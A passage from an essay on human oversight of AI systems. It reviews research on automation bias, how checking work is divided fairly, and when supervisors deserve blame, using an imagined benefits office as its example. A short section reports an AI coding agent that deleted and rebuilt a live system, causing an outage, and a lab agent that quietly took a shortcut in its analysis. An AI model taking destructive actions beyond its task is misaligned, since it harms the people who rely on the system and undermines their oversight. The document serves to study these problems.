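*Lean back or lean in?* also reports the Berlin group's own experiment with a robot as the first checker. The researchers recruited 44 students and analysed the results of 42. The students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the group could record where each student looked and for how long.

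In one condition, students worked alone on unmarked boards. In the other, students received boards on which a robot arm called Panda had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's inspection was staged so that its marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, after which it missed five defects.

The students working with a robot partner found, on average, 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five. The researchers had expected the students with a robot to search less of each board and spend less time on it, but both groups uncovered about 90% of the image area and sped up from about 19 seconds an image to about 11. Both groups also said they had worked hard and felt responsible.

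The most likely explanation is that they looked at the defects without noticing them. The paper cites two earlier studies with the same pattern. In one, people opened the information that would have revealed an automated assistant's error and still missed the error. In the other, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight.

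The evidence for this experiment's main result is modest. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test for a decline, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. It's also unclear how much of the decline came from students thinking of the robot as a colleague. Students in the solo group had been finding unmarked defects for over an hour, while those with the robot had seen every defect marked. The students with the robot may just have lost practice or learned to trust the marks.

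The benefits office needs different records to tell whether Chloe is checking less or detecting less. If she is skipping files, the manager can see this in the log and ask her why. But the log can show only that she opened the payslips and kept the file on her screen for six minutes, not that she noticed the September wages appearing twice. If she is reading every page without much attention, the manager can find this out only from her record of errors found and missed.

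The robot experiment also resembles the office's ordinary single check, because the AI system has gone through the file before any caseworker sees it, so Ben already has its work to rely on. In another of Skitka's experiments, 39 students with an automated aid reported afterwards how far it had let them off-load responsibility for monitoring. Those who reported off-loading more tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44) and follow more bad instructions (0.66). Some may just have been describing accurately how much they had relied on the aid, but the results are consistent with the idea that people can share a burden with a machine much as they do with a colleague.

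### Crews against individuals

Skitka's report also contains the most direct comparison of one supervisor with two. In it, 144 students used a simple flight simulation, 48 working alone and 96 in crews of two. An automated aid announced events and told participants how to respond, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that their gauges and map were always accurate. Both crew members had to monitor the system, but the pilot pressed all the buttons while the co-pilot worked through multiplication problems.

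On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. In *Automation bias and errors*, the journal account of this research, Skitka and colleagues (2000) likewise found that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

This result is harder to explain as a small effect that went undetected. If a person alone follows about half of the wrong instructions, two independent monitors should both be fooled only about a quarter of the time. Crews should then have followed about half as many wrong instructions as individuals. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, a difference that large would have been hard to miss, so the crew members clearly weren't working as independent checks.

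Cymek and colleagues point out that their experiment did not measure what each person monitored, so it cannot separate loafing from other causes of the result. The co-pilot might have been busy multiplying, or might have noticed the mistake after the pilot had pressed the button. Both could happen in an office where the second reader has cases of her own and a payment goes out as soon as the first reader approves it.

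Participants whose training explained automation bias followed fewer of the wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Neither telling people that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a clear effect. No form of training reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. An office that can afford a short course or a second reader, but not both, might therefore try the course first, at least for files where the danger is that Ben will accept a bad recommendation.

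### From the laboratory to the office

Most of these participants were students who supervised an unfamiliar system for less than two hours, and no claimant would have lost money through their carelessness. They confirmed a diagnosis with two clicks or searched a picture, whereas Ben spends six minutes comparing documents. The experiments are good evidence that sharing a monitoring task can reduce attention to it, but a manager cannot use them to estimate how much attention her own staff would lose.

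The loss could be greater at work than in a laboratory, where people know that somebody is watching them and so tend to loaf less. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Linda Onnasch, the senior author of the robot study, expects a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Cymek says in the same article that measuring the problem would require tests in real workplaces with skilled workers.

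By contrast, *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen*, by psychologists at the University of Münster, reports that people often work harder in groups, both in field studies and in the laboratory. This happens mainly when they feel that the others depend on them. These findings come from teamwork in general, not from redundant checking, where each person is partly dispensable by design, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Chloe has little reason to feel indispensable when she repeats Ana's check, but she might if she is the only one who understands self-employed income and Ana relies on her for it. Choosing a second reader with different knowledge would then reduce the number of errors both readers miss and give the second reader a reason to look.

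There is less evidence about groups that review modern AI advice. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals using an AI system to assess whether offenders would commit further crimes. The groups made fairer decisions, as measured by whether accuracy was equal for different people, and were more willing to give the AI credit for correct decisions. The groups decided jointly, so these results are weak evidence about two people checking separately. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, who studied peers making decisions with AI assistance in *When in Doubt!*, also describe understanding of how groups work with AI as limited.

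The benefits office could gather its own evidence by sending 50 of the claims with irregular wages to both Ben and Chloe each week, without telling either which files the other has, and recording their findings separately. The second readings would take five hours a week. The manager could then compare these results with those from weeks when both know they are sharing the files, to see whether sharing makes them less careful.

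The double readings would also help the manager estimate how many errors still get through. After about 16 weeks, the shared files would have contained about 50 errors. Suppose Ben found 30, Chloe found 30, and 18 were the same. Chloe caught 18 of Ben's 30, or 60%. If their misses are independent, her 30 finds should also be about 60% of all the errors, which gives a total of 50. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate would be too low if Ben and Chloe tended to miss the same errors. At a correlation of 0.5, they would have 24 finds in common, and the manager would estimate 37 or 38 errors instead of 50.

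## Sharing the work of supervision fairly

The calculations so far have counted an hour of checking the same whoever does it, but the caseworkers will not see it that way. Ana could accept that the office would catch 0.9 more errors a week if she checked for 40 hours instead of 25, and still think the office was taking advantage of her. To meet the fairness standard, the office needs a reason it can defend to her.

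### What the caseworkers are sharing

The four caseworkers work 160 hours a week between them. Checking takes 100 of those hours, which leaves 60 for interviews, appeals and everything else, or 15 hours each under an equal split.

Supervisors who work equal hours can still have unequal burdens. Reading files is dull when 98 recommendations in every 100 are right. If Ben spends his 25 hours reading files while Dev spends his looking for patterns in the system's decisions, Dev has the better job. Checking also takes time from work that might help a supervisor's career. Chloe wants to become an appeals officer and needs practice with appeals, so she loses more from an hour of checking than a colleague who is happy in his current job. Supervisors also share exposure to blame.

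They also share authority. Persson and Hedlund (2021) argue in *The future of AI in our hands?* that whoever gives a person a responsibility must also give her the influence to meet it. They call it immoral and irrational, for example, for an association's annual meeting to make the board responsible for the finances but forbid it to decide on any economic activity. Ben would be in the board's position if he needed the manager's signature for every override and she rarely gave it. Influence also makes responsibility attractive to some people. Dev may enjoy being the person who can switch the system off, and Ben, who has the dull share of the work, could fairly ask for more say in how the office uses the system.

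Supervision work can grow after an organisation has shared it out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026 the developers were producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer.

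The reviewers did not do twice as much careful reading. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which suggests that each reviewer looked at about 60% more changes than before. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, although that is a coarse test of quality.

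He and colleagues do not report how the extra reviewing was divided among people or ranks, although they do break down the extra output by rank. After adopting AI, engineers below senior rank produced about 27% more changes, senior engineers 42% more and managers 86% more. The only evidence about how reviewing was divided is in an appendix, where they note that a few very prolific reviewers raise the average number of reviews. The load was clearly uneven, but these reviewers could have been the most skilled, the most senior or the most willing, and they may have been doing most of the reviewing before AI arrived. A manager who wants to know whether a growing load is fair has to count each person's hours, because the average could double while most people's hours hardly changed.

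### Equal duties and equal gains

Persson and Hedlund take five principles from the debate over who should deal with climate change: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. They use them to ask how far individuals, as opposed to companies and governments, are responsible for guiding the development of AI. The principles can also be applied to dividing supervision inside an office, though the setting differs because caseworkers have a manager who can assign them tasks and an employer who pays them for the work.

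Effectiveness largely overlaps with the outcome standard. Persson and Hedlund value effectiveness as a means to other ends, and add that a distribution people find grossly unfair will fail in practice, however effective it seems.

When four people have the same job and the same pay, equal hours are a sensible place to start. Persson and Hedlund cite the philosopher Peter Singer, who suggests starting with equal shares for climate change too, and departing from them only for good reasons. They then distinguish two things an egalitarian might want. The office could divide the duty itself equally, at 25 hours each, or divide it in a way that makes something else more equal, such as what each caseworker gains from the system.

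Suppose that before the system arrived, Chloe spent 38 hours a week working out entitlements by hand and her three colleagues spent 30 hours each. The system now does all of that work, which saves 128 hours a week, but checking its results takes 100. The net saving is 28 hours, or 7 hours each if everyone gains equally. Chloe must then spend 31 hours a week checking, and each of her colleagues 23.

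Chloe can object that this leaves her 9 hours a week for other work while everyone else has 17. She had the most tedious job before, and equalising the gains would preserve her disadvantage. Her objection seems right unless something justified the old division, such as higher pay for whoever did more of the calculating. The opposite complaint about equal duties is that they ignore real differences between people. Persson and Hedlund think that differences in knowledge, power and money make full equality impossible in their own subject. The complaint is weaker among four trained caseworkers who can all read a file.

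Gains matter more when one person benefits by making work for others. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about code changes written largely by AI. Respondents said they were willing to review such changes if the author had kept them small, explained and tested them, and would answer for them later. Otherwise, that work falls to reviewers. These are people's own accounts of how they would behave, but the same problem could easily arise in the benefits office. If Chloe used the system to clear her claims in half the time and left Ben to work out which payslips it had relied on, she would save time partly by adding to his work. She could make up for it by reading more files, but attaching the payslips might save time for both of them.

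### If Ben chose the system

Suppose Ben compared three products and recommended this one. Many people would say he should therefore do more of the checking. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, describes the general view behind this, which is that how fair it is to burden someone varies with their responsibility for what made the burden necessary. For instance, we think it fairer to demand compensation from someone who is more responsible for a harm.

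The political theorist David Miller's theory of remedial responsibility, which he first developed in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), is useful here. It addresses who must put a bad situation right when several people or countries could do so. As Brooks explains in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Miller looks for connections between the possible helpers and the people in need. A helper may have caused the harm, been at fault for it or benefited from it, or may be able to help or belong to the same community. Miller's main cases are nations and the world's poor, and his theory starts from people who are already badly off, whereas most checking aims to prevent harm. However, Persson and Hedlund note that writers also use the idea of remedial responsibility for harm that will arise unless somebody acts, so extending the theory to checking is a small step.

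Ben helped cause every wrong recommendation the system makes, because without him the office might have bought something else. But he is not necessarily at fault. If he read the test results and chose the best of the three products, he did his job. If he never opened the results, and they showed that the product he chose often counted wages twice, he is partly to blame for the claimants' losses.

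Persson and Hedlund adapt desert to the future, suggesting that people who create either risks or the prospect of benefits should take on more responsibility for how AI develops. This makes sense if responsibility means having a say, but much less sense if it means doing a chore. If Ben's choice had halved the number of errors, it would be strange to give him eight extra hours of reading files in return.

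The main objection to giving Ben more supervision work because he chose the system is that nobody will volunteer to choose the next one. The manager also approved the purchase, and the office as a whole wanted a system. A reasonable reply is to let different connections to the system justify different tasks. Even if Ben chose carefully, he could fairly be asked to explain the system's limits to the others and argue with the supplier, which he is probably best placed to do anyway. Extra hours of checking would be fair only if he chose carelessly, and they should end once he has made good the damage.

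### If Dev has caring duties and Ana is the ablest

Dev looks after his father and sometimes has to leave at short notice. The checks must be finished before payments go out each afternoon, while most of his other work can wait until the evening. An hour of checking is therefore harder on him than on his colleagues. Persson and Hedlund report that people often appeal to need in climate ethics, arguing that those who already carry heavy burdens should carry less of a new one.

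Any of Ana, Ben and Chloe might have a sick parent or a small child one day, so a rule that lightened the load of whoever was in that position would protect them all. This gives them a reason to work longer while Dev's father is ill, though they could object that they did not cause his illness. The office can also take on part of the burden by paying for temporary help.

Persson and Hedlund also worry that vulnerable people who are given less responsibility because of their needs may lose influence too, and that others may use their circumstances as an excuse to exclude them. Dev could avoid this by reading fewer files while keeping the audit, which he can do at any time of day, and the authority to stop the system. Persson and Hedlund prefer to define need as vulnerability to the effects of AI. In the benefits office, the most vulnerable people are the claimants. Giving them files to check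 would be a poor way to meet their need, but the office could show them the evidence behind a decision and act on their corrections.

Communal ties also bear on Dev's case. Miller holds that we have an additional reason to help people who share our nationality, though it doesn't override a stranger's greater need. Brooks argues that other shared identities, including religion and perhaps a profession, can work the same way. These ties cannot settle which caseworker should check most, because all four belong to the same office, but they do give Dev's colleagues more reason to cover for him than for a stranger. The danger is that caseworkers might favour some claimants. If Chloe read the files of people from her own neighbourhood more carefully, others would get a worse service from a public office. Brooks's condition that outsiders must still receive everything they are due would rule that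 out.

Ana's ability is a different kind of reason. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a discussion of Miller's work, reports his complaint that the capacity principle conflates how effective a person would be with how burdensome she would find the task. The best swimmer on the beach may seem to have the greatest duty to save a drowning child, but the rescue might be less burdensome for someone else. Ana catches the most errors, but long hours at the screen might give her migraines, while Ben catches fewer and likes the quiet. Ana's effectiveness is a reason to choose her, on the grounds given in Goodin's account of task-responsibility. But if fairness means asking the most of whoever would find the work least burdensome, it is a reason to choose Ben.

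Many people also feel that an ability principle punishes Ana for becoming good at her job. Persson and Hedlund answer that responsibility brings influence and can be an honour, so it is not simply a punishment. That answer suits someone who helps steer AI development better than it suits someone who reads 400 benefit claims a week. The office could offer Ana something more concrete, such as a higher grade or first choice of the appeals.

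Persson and Hedlund's stronger reply is that ability can change. Nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, so ability always limits how the office may share the work. But if fairness calls for a larger share from people who are currently less able, others have a duty to help them improve. In the benefits office this duty falls mainly on the manager, who can arrange the training. If the manager has never tried to raise the others' 60%, she can't keep using Ana's 90% to justify Ana's hours.

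### Shares in proportion to claims

From these reasons, the office can work out whose share should be larger or smaller, but not by how much. The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness offers at least a general rule. As Wintein and Heilmann (2024) explain in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a duty owed to the person herself, not just a general reason to do good. In one of the paper's examples, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Their claims to repayment are equally strong, so he should repay half of each debt, giving 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio.

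Broome's theory concerns goods, and nobody has a claim to more checking, so the office can apply the theory by dividing the 60 hours a week that are free of checking. If all four claims are equally strong, each caseworker gets 15 of these hours, which is the equal split again. If Dev's caring duties make his claim twice as strong as each colleague's, he gets 24 hours and the others get 12 each. Dev then checks for 16 hours a week and each of the others for 28.

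Proportion alone is a weak requirement. On Broome's view, Romeo would be just as fair if he gave Abram 5 and Benvolio 15 and kept the rest. Wintein and Heilmann think that fairness also has an absolute side, because some claims do not depend on how anyone else fares. Fairness requires satisfying those claims as far as possible, even at some cost to proportion. Suppose the office has promised every caseworker 10 hours a week away from checking. With 1,000 claims, it can keep the promise. With 1,500 claims, checking takes 150 hours and leaves each caseworker only 2.5 hours. The four have equal shares, but the office has broken its promise to all of them. Telling reviewers that everyone is in the same position would therefore be a poor answer if their load had doubled, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

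Some burdens cannot be divided. For example, if payments go out automatically on Christmas Day, one of the four caseworkers has to be on call to stop the system. For a good that only one person can have, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, which Sharadin (2016) describes in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* as a substitute for satisfying every claim. Each person's chance of winning should be proportional to the strength of their claim. Here the good is the day off, which three of the four can have, so with equal claims each has a 75% chance. If Dev's claim is 1.2 times as strong as each of the others', he should have an 86% chance and they should each have 71%. If it is twice as strong, his proportional chance would be 120%, so he gets the day off and the other three draw lots to decide who works.

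Nobody can say whether Dev's claim is 1.2 or 1.4 times as strong as Ben's, but in this case the office doesn't need to know. Dev should be exempt if his claim is at least one and a half times as strong as a colleague's, and if it is only slightly stronger, an equal draw is close enough. Whoever loses should also hear why she ought to accept the result, a demand that Spiekermann (2021) discusses in *Good reasons for losers*. If Chloe draws Christmas Day, the manager can tell her that she had the same chance as Ana and Ben, and that she would have been exempt herself in Dev's situation.

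A fair lottery may still be the wrong way to decide. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He thinks tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that you should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. If Dev is the only person who knows how to stop the system, the office should put him on call this Christmas and teach somebody else before the next one.

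### How much the choice of principle matters

The different reasons lead to quite different working weeks for the caseworkers. In the table, when Ben is held responsible for a careless choice, the rota gives him eight more hours than each of his colleagues. The last row is the 40-hour week favoured under the outcome standard.

| Reason for the rota | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Chloe's hours | Dev's hours | Errors caught |
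|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duties | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 13.5 |
| Equal gains from the system | 23 | 23 | 31 | 23 | 13.4 |
| Ben's careless choice | 23 | 31 | 23 | 23 | 13.4 |
| Dev's caring duties | 28 | 28 | 28 | 16 | 13.7 |
| Ana's ability | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14.4 |

In the first four rows, Dev's hours vary from 16 to 25 and Ben's from 23 to 31, but the number of errors caught hardly changes. The choice among these rotas makes almost no difference to the claimants, so the office can base it on what the caseworkers could accept. The result depends on who has which characteristic. If Ana were the one with caring duties, she would check for 16 hours and the office would catch 13.0 errors, half an error fewer than under the equal split.

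According to Brooks, Miller says that "there is no algorithm" for weighing the reasons against one another and that we have to rely on our intuitions about their relative importance. The manager's intuitions may differ from Chloe's, so how the office decides matters. Rahman and colleagues describe an existing framework for judging fairness in code review by how consistent the procedure is, how people are treated and how open the decision is, as well as by the outcome. The benefits office could publish everyone's hours with the reason for each departure from 25, and let the caseworkers challenge them.

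The principles conflict here partly because the example gives each caseworker a different characteristic. In Persson and Hedlund's own subject, the principles often agree, because the large companies that create the risks also have the knowledge and power to reduce them. Within an office, the manager is usually in that position. She approved the purchase, her budget benefits from the hours saved, and she has the authority to change the system or stop using it. Under the principles of causal contribution, benefit and capacity, she should bear a larger share of the burden than any rota of four caseworkers shows. She may be too busy or too out of practice to read files well, but she can contribute in other ways, such as spending some of the savings on a fifth caseworker. That would reduce each caseworker's equal share from 25 hours to 20.

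## Blaming supervisors for errors they could not prevent

A rota affects how much blame each supervisor may face, as well as how many hours they work. Ana misses about 26 errors a year if she checks for 25 hours a week and about 42 if she checks for 40, although she is just as careful. After each error, the claimant may ask who approved the decision. The manager could pay Ana for the extra hours, but no amount of pay would make it fair to blame her for an error she could not have caught.

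### Knowledge and control

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge, to people who supervise AI systems. Supervisors are to blame only if they caused or contributed to the harm and understand why it happened and how they could have prevented it. Some supervisors of opaque or very fast systems do not meet these conditions, so blaming them is unfair, even if the organisation has given them the job of catching every error.

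The benefits office could put Ben in this position in two ways. It could ask him to sign off fraud-risk scores that he has the power to reject but cannot check against the file. It could also send out each decision as soon as the system makes it, and have Ben read the files in the afternoon. He might spot the double-counted wages at once, but the refusal would already have been sent. He would deserve blame if he failed to report the error, but not for failing to stop the refusal.

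Ignorance is an excuse only if the person could not reasonably have avoided it. Supervisors of newer systems often cannot reasonably avoid it. AI agents take a goal from a user, plan the steps and carry them out with other software. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) found that their builders tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts but do much less to help people understand what an agent has done. In one study it describes, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read, and Ben has six minutes per file.

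Checking only the final answer is quicker but can miss a serious fault. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly to represent all of them, and by luck the result was close enough to pass. The researchers were testing agents and nobody was blaming them for the agents' mistakes, so the fieldwork is better evidence that supervisors lack knowledge than that organisations blame them unfairly.

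### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator may take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control. This protects the technological system, rather than people, at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of water, and the automatic system shut down the reactor. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water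 and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish points out that the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. A presidential commission criticised the management and the control room but still concluded that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

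Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. They had considerable control, since they could override the automatic pumps, but they were acting on false information. Their best excuse is therefore that they did not know the water level. Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate a pattern, so her cases don't show how often organisations treat operators this way.

### Measuring what a supervisor adds

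Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, developed a way to measure how much a person contributes to a decision beyond what the automation already fixes. They call it the Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, give this formula for a simple alert system:

Resp(*X*) = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

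Here *X* is the person's action and *Y* is the system's output. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, which measures how uncertain an observer would be about what the person will do:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

*H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the observer knows the system's output. The person's responsibility is 0 if the output lets the observer predict the action perfectly, and 1 if it doesn't help at all.

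Suppose the benefits system recommends paying half the time and refusing the other half, and is wrong equally often in each case. Ben overrides the 1.2% of recommendations that he finds to be wrong and approves the rest. *H*(*X*) is 1 and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is about 0.09, so his measured responsibility is 9%. Ana overrides 1.8%, so her measured responsibility is 13%.

Douer and colleagues applied the model to the control room of a dairy in Israel. Sensors send an alert when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor sends an alert for a container that still holds milk. The dairy also receives about 3,900 correct alerts a month, so 99.975% of alerts are right.

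Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty nine times out of ten, so even when an operator thinks an alert is false, it has a 99.8% chance of being correct. Going to look takes 15 minutes and costs the dairy 750 shekels if the alert was correct, while flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. For an operator who doubts the alert, the expected cost is about 748 shekels for going to look and about 11 for pressing the button, so the best policy is always to press it. An observer who knows the alert can then predict the operator's action perfectly, so the operator's measured responsibility is zero.

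Douer and colleagues gave staff at a dairy a scenario in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator thought the man in the scenario had little responsibility for the loss, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all held him fully responsible. In another scenario, the operator doubted a correct alert and caused a delay by going to check it. Three of the four who had blamed him for the lost milk also held him responsible for the delay, so they blamed him both for trusting the system and for doubting it. The researchers call these answers anecdotal because they come from only five people.

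The critics had a point about the ruined milk, because a call to the shift supervisor would probably have exposed the fault. He had filled that container half an hour before the alert, and a container usually lasts about four hours. The model leaves out the option of calling someone. However, an alert arrives about every ten minutes, and the expected loss from obeying an average one is only about 1.3 shekels, so calling each time would probably waste more than it saved. The operator deserves blame only if he had a particular reason to doubt this alert. The dairy could give operators such a reason by displaying when each container was last full.

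A ResQu score of zero does not excuse everyone who gets it. If Ben approved every recommendation without reading the files, he would also score zero, and he would be at fault. The dairy operator has an excuse because following the alerts was the best policy. A caseworker who ignored the system and tossed a coin would score 100%. ResQu measures a person's influence on decisions in general, so it is useful for finding supervisors who have no real influence, but not for deciding who is to blame for a particular error.

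### Feeling responsible

Supervisors' own sense of responsibility is not a reliable guide either. Faas and colleagues asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos, each with an emergency such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI support tool left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. The drone crashed in the last video, and participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they were responsible.

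People with only one available action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. The difference was large (*H* = 98.87, *p* < 0.001, where *H* is a statistic for comparing ranked answers). They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. The groups with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from each other. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

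But the experimenters had arranged the last video so that every action led to a crash, and people with several options still felt more responsible for losing the drone. Earlier mistakes may explain some of this, because the groups with more options had also crashed more drones in the first nine videos. Even so, the result suggests that an office could make Ben feel responsible by giving him choices that change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

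The participants were novices, and no real drone was at risk. The experiment also measured how responsible they felt, not whether they deserved blame. Ben might feel guilty about a wrong fraud score because he is conscientious, even if he could not have known it was wrong.

### Faults before the error

A supervisor who could not have caught an error may have been at fault earlier. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) explain this reply with the example of a drunk driver. He may have no control over the car when it crashes, but we hold him responsible because he had control when he decided to drink. Similarly, Ben might be at fault for accepting a role he could not perform. If the manager gives him 300 files to check in ten hours, and he says nothing and signs every file as checked, he misleads both the manager and the claimants.

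The comparison with drink-driving is harsh on most supervisors. The driver could easily have stayed sober, and everybody knows that drinking makes a crash more likely. Ben might lose his job if he refused the files, and it could take him months to discover that he cannot judge the fraud scores. If he warned the manager and she sent him the files anyway, the earlier fault is hers. Even if he should have refused, his fault was accepting the role, and it would be unfair to treat him as though he had examined each error and let it through.

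Organisations that look for an earlier fault behind an error can also look in the wrong place. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), a commentary, argues that required human review often shields the organisation from liability by giving it a legal defence and somebody to blame. It describes how, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding a live system instead of repairing a fault in it. According to the commentary, which relies on a blog for Amazon's response, the company attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad.

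Nobody could have interrupted Kiro in time, but narrower permissions might have prevented the deletion. Whether the engineer was at fault depends on who set the permissions and whether that person could have foreseen how the agent would use them. Medsker and Virmani add that Amazon required two people to approve changes made by human engineers but had not extended this rule to the agent. If so, people other than the engineer could also have reduced the risk.

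### Owing an answer

Ben can owe the claimant an answer without deserving blame. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an explanation and an assurance that he took care, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

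Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you fail to take your children to the beach today, your reason for taking them remains, and you should do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow. The driver had a reason to protect pedestrians and can no longer protect this one, so Kiener argues that answering to the parents is part of the next best thing.

Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement of his. In Porter and colleagues' account of moral responsibility, it is also fair to ask someone for reasons only if they could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. Kiener says his own argument is not conclusive. But even his critics could agree that the driver should speak to the parents out of decency, so the practical difference may be small.

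In the benefits office, Ben could tell the claimant which documents he read and admit that he had no way to check her fraud score. The conversation would be uncomfortable, but it seems fair to ask that of someone who signed the decision. It would be less fair if the manager kept his answers for a disciplinary hearing, because Ben could then hardly tell the questions from an accusation.

Kiener concludes that when AI causes harm, many people are usually responsible, rather than no one. Suppose an engineer writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when fog seems to clear, and the owner fits tyres with less grip. Neither choice alone would cause a crash, but together they do. Both people contributed to the crash and had a duty to guard against crashes, so each is answerable for the whole of it. By the same reasoning, the supplier's engineers, the manager who bought the benefits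 system and Ben could all owe the claimant an answer.

This creates a different problem because, according to Kiener, holding everyone answerable is impractical, but singling out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone can volunteer to take responsibility, so that others can hold that person answerable without injustice. The manager would be a suitable volunteer. If she pressed Ben to volunteer instead, he would be in the moral crumple zone again.

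Kiener's view therefore supports the complaint that singling out the nearest supervisor is unfair. But it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, because everyone involved could be answerable without being at fault. Kiener argues that if people answer properly for harms, there may be no need to blame anyone unless their answers reveal a fault. His account fits some supervisors better than others, because he sets aside the difficulties about responsibility for omissions. Ben's approval helped cause the refusal, but if Dev failed to audit the system, it is less clear that this omission caused anything.

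### Whether a responsibility gap can be welcome

Mainz and colleagues question the assumption that somebody ought to be responsible for every error. They imagine a government choosing between human officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial help. Both would make the same number and kinds of errors, but with the AI system, nobody would be fully responsible for them. Many people would prefer the officials for that reason. Mainz and colleagues argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, which is a reason to prefer the AI system.

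Being responsible for wrongdoing harms people partly through punishment, blame and guilt, but Mainz and colleagues, following Tadros, think it is also bad in itself. Suppose your daughter and another woman are in hospital after a fight. One of them attacked the other, and nobody will ever know which. You would still hope that your daughter was not the attacker, even though she could never be punished for the attack or remember it.

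The example is persuasive, but it concerns a deliberate attack. Ben's parents would be much less troubled to learn that he had missed an error after six minutes of careful checking. Also, a supervisor who had neither knowledge nor control has done no wrong. A responsibility gap would protect him only from undeserved blame, and the office can do that by not blaming him.

People also gain something from being responsible for good decisions. Mainz and colleagues reply with a calculation in which each right decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and each wrong one −10. If officials are right only four times in ten, the average is

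(0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × −10) = −2,

which is worse than the 0 that results when no person is responsible. But the average is positive whenever officials are right more than half the time. In the benefits office, with equal shares and no wrong overrides, 993.5 of every 1,000 decisions are right after checking, so the average is nearly +10. For the caseworkers to be better off without the responsibility, a wrong decision would have to be about 150 times as bad for them as a right one is good.

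That figure includes credit for every correct recommendation caseworkers approve, which is generous. If only the 20 errors count, caseworkers catch 13.5 and miss 6.5, so the wrong decisions outweigh the right ones if each matters slightly more than twice as much. Mainz and colleagues think that doing wrong can matter more than doing right, so their argument might succeed on this narrower count. However, many of the 6.5 missed errors would be honest mistakes rather than wrongdoing.

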